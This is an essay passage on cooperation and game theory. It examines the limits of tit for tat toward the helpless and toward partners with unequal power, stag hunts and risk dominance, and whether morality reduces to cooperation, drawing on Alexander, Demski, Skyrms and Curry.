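The proposal's best defence is that its standard has to cover everyone an act affects. A villager who pays for her flour cooperates with the millers, who have secretly agreed to overcharge her. In their treatment of her, the millers defect on a cooperator, as the robbers do on the bank's customers. People can be trustworthy towards some people and not others, so an accomplice may be right to rely on a robber even though the bank would be foolish to hire him.

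This makes conduct harder to judge, because an onlooker who sees two people keep a bargain also has to find out whether it harmed anyone else. The village can't count every loss to an outsider as a defection, since a miller who honestly lowers his prices takes customers from his rival. The village therefore needs rules about which losses people may impose on each other.

### People who cannot repay

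A bedridden woman cannot help with anyone's harvest. A neighbour playing tit for tat would help her once and then stop, just as he would with a cheat. He could excuse her absence as an accident, but she will be absent next year too.

Treating her as a defector would be a mistake even on the proposal's own terms. People playing tit for tat withhold help to make defection unprofitable, but that can't change the behaviour of someone who has no choice. She is also no threat to her neighbours, who can decide for themselves how much to give her. It makes more sense to say she is neither a cooperator nor a defector in this respect, which leaves open whether anyone should help her.

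Self-interest can give people a reason to care for the sick. Suppose one villager in ten falls ill each year, and caring for a patient takes 1 point in total from the others and gives her 3. If everyone is equally likely to fall ill, then under a rule that the healthy look after the sick, each villager can expect to lose 0.1 points a year and gain 0.3. That gives them all a reason to adopt the rule, but no reason to include someone who has been disabled from birth, because they already know that she will never contribute.

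Reputation can give her neighbours a reason to help her, if they choose to use it that way. She has never let anyone down, so they could label her good and think badly of anyone who refused to help her. Each neighbour would then have to help her to keep a good label. But a village that labelled her bad and excused everyone from helping her might be just as stable.

Some people help without any such incentive. Scott Alexander observes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that tit for tat doesn't cover how to treat the poor, because the question never comes up in the game. In his essay *The Early Christian Strategy*, he asks how the early Christians prospered when they seemed to cooperate with everyone, including their persecutors. They nursed pagans during plagues, at great risk to themselves. The emperor Julian, who opposed them, complained that they supported "not only their poor, but ours as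 well".

Alexander contrasts the early Christians, who cooperated unconditionally, with the mystery cults of the time, whose members helped each other and kept freeloaders out, much as conditional cooperators would. He would have expected the cults to do better, because defectors can easily invade a population of unconditional cooperators.

He suggests several explanations but calls them all weak. Kindness to outsiders may have been good advertising. Such a demanding rule may also have attracted unusually good people, whom others wanted to join. A group that tolerates freeloaders saves itself the trouble of policing them. Or the kindness may have been a side effect of the Christians' love of God, while something else about their religion made it succeed.

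An obvious objection is that survivors are a biased sample. If a hundred sects had tried the same strategy and ninety-nine had disappeared, people today would still know about the one that succeeded and wonder how it did. Alexander raises this problem himself, saying he has heard good things about the Cathars, a medieval sect whose enemies wiped them out. The Quakers who founded Pennsylvania made repeated compromises, and in 1755 they resigned from its government so that others could fight a war.

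It is also doubtful that the early Christians cooperated unconditionally. Alexander quotes Paul's advice to the Corinthians that it is better to be cheated than to sue a fellow Christian. One chapter earlier, Paul tells them to expel a man for sexual misconduct and not even to eat with such people. They gave charity freely but set conditions for membership. By the end of the fourth century, Christian emperors were banning pagan worship, so the religion's later success is not evidence that unconditional cooperation works.

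The early Christians are evidence that a group can be generous to helpless people without being ruined. A farmer who gives a sick stranger a loaf of bread knows in advance what she will lose, whereas a dishonest business partner can keep taking from her. She can feed the stranger and still refuse to lend money to a cheat.

### Partners with unequal power

The prisoner's dilemma usually gives both players the same payoffs, so each has as much to lose from a quarrel as the other. But a landlord may have less to lose than his tenant. Suppose they have the usual payoffs, except that the landlord can easily find someone else to work his land. If they fall out for good, the tenant gets 1 point a season and the landlord gets 2.5.

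If both play grim trigger, the tenant still has reason to cooperate once *w* reaches 0.5, but the landlord does only when *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), or 0.8. If the landlord could get 3 points or more from other tenants, her threat to leave would not give him reason to cooperate at any *w*.

Unequal power also affects how unfair an arrangement can become. In a very long relationship, the landlord could break his side of the bargain in almost two seasons out of three and the tenant would still do better to stay. At that rate, he would average about 4.3 points a season and she just over 1. He would tolerate the same behavior from her in fewer than one season in six.

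Abram Demski points out in *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020) that real games are less symmetrical than the prisoner's dilemma, so it is often unclear what a fair split would be.

The proposal correctly classifies the landlord as untrustworthy, because he defects on someone who cooperates with him. It is less reliable for the tenant, who may have kept every agreement only because she couldn't risk a quarrel. If she finally works slowly in protest, her neighbours may remember it longer than the landlord's routine cheating.

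The proposal's remedy also fails the tenant, because she loses more than the landlord does if she stops cooperating. She needs other people to act with her. If all the tenants in the district agreed to leave any landlord who cheated one of them, a quarrel might leave him with 1 point a season instead of 2.5, and a *w* of 0.5 would then be enough to keep him honest. This is the same kind of agreement as the millers', and the tenants could also use it to pressure an honest landlord.

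### Stag hunts

A player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting on a cooperator. In a stag hunt, she does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates too. The name comes from a story by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, although any of them can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these typical payoffs:

| | Second player hunts stag | Second player hunts hare |
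|---|---|---|
| **First player hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First player hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting stag is the cooperative move. R is now the highest payoff and S the lowest, with T and P in between. The game has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare.

A player who hunts hare gets 3 points whatever her partner does, so she has nothing to gain by deceiving him. If she thinks he will hunt stag with probability *p*, she can expect 4*p* points from joining him, so she should join him only if *p* is above 3/4. If she has no idea what he will do and treats both moves as equally likely, she expects 2 points from the stag and 3 from the hare. Game theorists then call hunting hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. In general, it is risk-dominant when

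T + P > R + S.

In this stag hunt, T + P is 6 and R + S is 4, so a player who refuses to hunt stag is showing doubt about her partner rather than greed.

Doubt matters more in larger groups. Suppose a hunt succeeds only if everyone turns up, and a hunter thinks each of the others is 90% likely to do so. She should join if the hunt needs two other people, because there is an 81% chance that both will come. If it needs three, the chance falls to 73% and she should hunt hare instead. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) finds the same problem in Hume, who wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot.

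Small details can change which game people are playing. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) describes two men in a rowing boat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If each has his own pair of oars, each will row regardless of what the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt. If each has a pair of oars but no dinner is waiting, each may prefer to rest while the other rows, which is a prisoner's dilemma. An observer who sees one man sitting idle needs to know about the oars and the dinner before judging him lazy.

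A player could learn more about her partner by seeing what he does when he moves second. In a stag hunt, if he knows she has already set out after the stag, he does best by joining her. If he still refuses, doubt about her can't be the reason. A village that wants more people to join its hunts should therefore start by reassuring them, perhaps by having the most trusted hunters commit first. Joining a hunt is weak evidence of good character, because a greedy person who expects company will hunt stag too.

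Skyrms showed that repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If two players must choose between grim trigger and always defect, and *w* is above 0.5, each does best by matching the other. At a *w* of 0.9, grim trigger scores 30 against itself and 9 against always defect, the same as tit for tat, while always defect scores 14 against grim trigger and 10 against itself. Because 30 + 9 is more than 14 + 10, grim trigger is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice if the other player is equally likely to pick either strategy. When *w* is between 0.5 and 0.6, always defect is risk-dominant, so even a willing cooperator may defect out of caution.

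This caution can spread through a whole population. Skyrms reports that if people meet at random and occasionally change strategy by chance, they spend almost all their time hunting hare. In a model he developed with Robin Pemantle, people could also learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters then found each other and did well, and the others gradually copied them, as long as people changed partners faster than strategies.

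Demski thinks most apparent prisoner's dilemmas resemble stag hunts, because people usually meet again, hear about each other or can sign contracts. But he points out that people who want to cooperate may still disagree about how. In his example, Alice and Bob want to meet at a pub but prefer different ones. If they meet, the one whose favourite they chose gets 20 points and the other gets 10. If each goes to their own favourite, they get 2 points each. Both would then seem uncooperative, even though each wanted to meet.

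A commenter applied Demski's idea to five standard examples of the prisoner's dilemma and thought it fit four, including climate negotiations and the Cold War arms race. The exception was advertising by rival companies, because the law limits what they can discuss, which makes it hard for them to coordinate.

Many relationships are stag hunts or disputes over terms, even if a single round looks like a prisoner's dilemma, so the premise that social life is full of prisoner's dilemmas is too simple. Cooperating with cooperators is still a sensible standard there. But before a village holds a refusal against someone, it should ask whether she had any reason to expect cooperation and whether the two sides had agreed on what cooperation meant.

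### Being cooperative and being good

Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes morality as coordination from morality as doing good. Coordination gives people with different aims rules that benefit them all. Doing good includes helping people who can offer nothing in return. The proposal concerns coordination, but helping the bedridden woman would be a case of doing good.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse argue that morality is entirely about cooperation and that moral rules are solutions to its recurring problems. They list seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. They then searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for passages that described such behaviour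 as morally good or bad. The behaviour was considered good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others.

This is good evidence that people almost everywhere approve of these behaviours, but much weaker evidence that morality contains nothing else, because the researchers searched only for the seven kinds. Returning favours is the only one that closely matches conditional cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Several of the others can do harm, as when robbers are loyal to their gang or officials defer to a cruel mayor.

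People who cooperate form a kind of coalition. Self-interest leads them to include anyone whose help they need or whose retaliation they fear, but it gives them no reason to include animals, people who have not been born yet, or anyone too weak to help or retaliate. A coalition may still protect these outsiders if some members care about them and the rest agree in exchange for something else. Cooperation then helps the members do good, but the motive comes from those who care.

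Suppose one farmer pays every debt but gives nothing to the hungry, while another gives away half her harvest, including grain she had already sold to a neighbour. Other villagers may well think the second farmer is the better person, but they should trust the first with the village's money.
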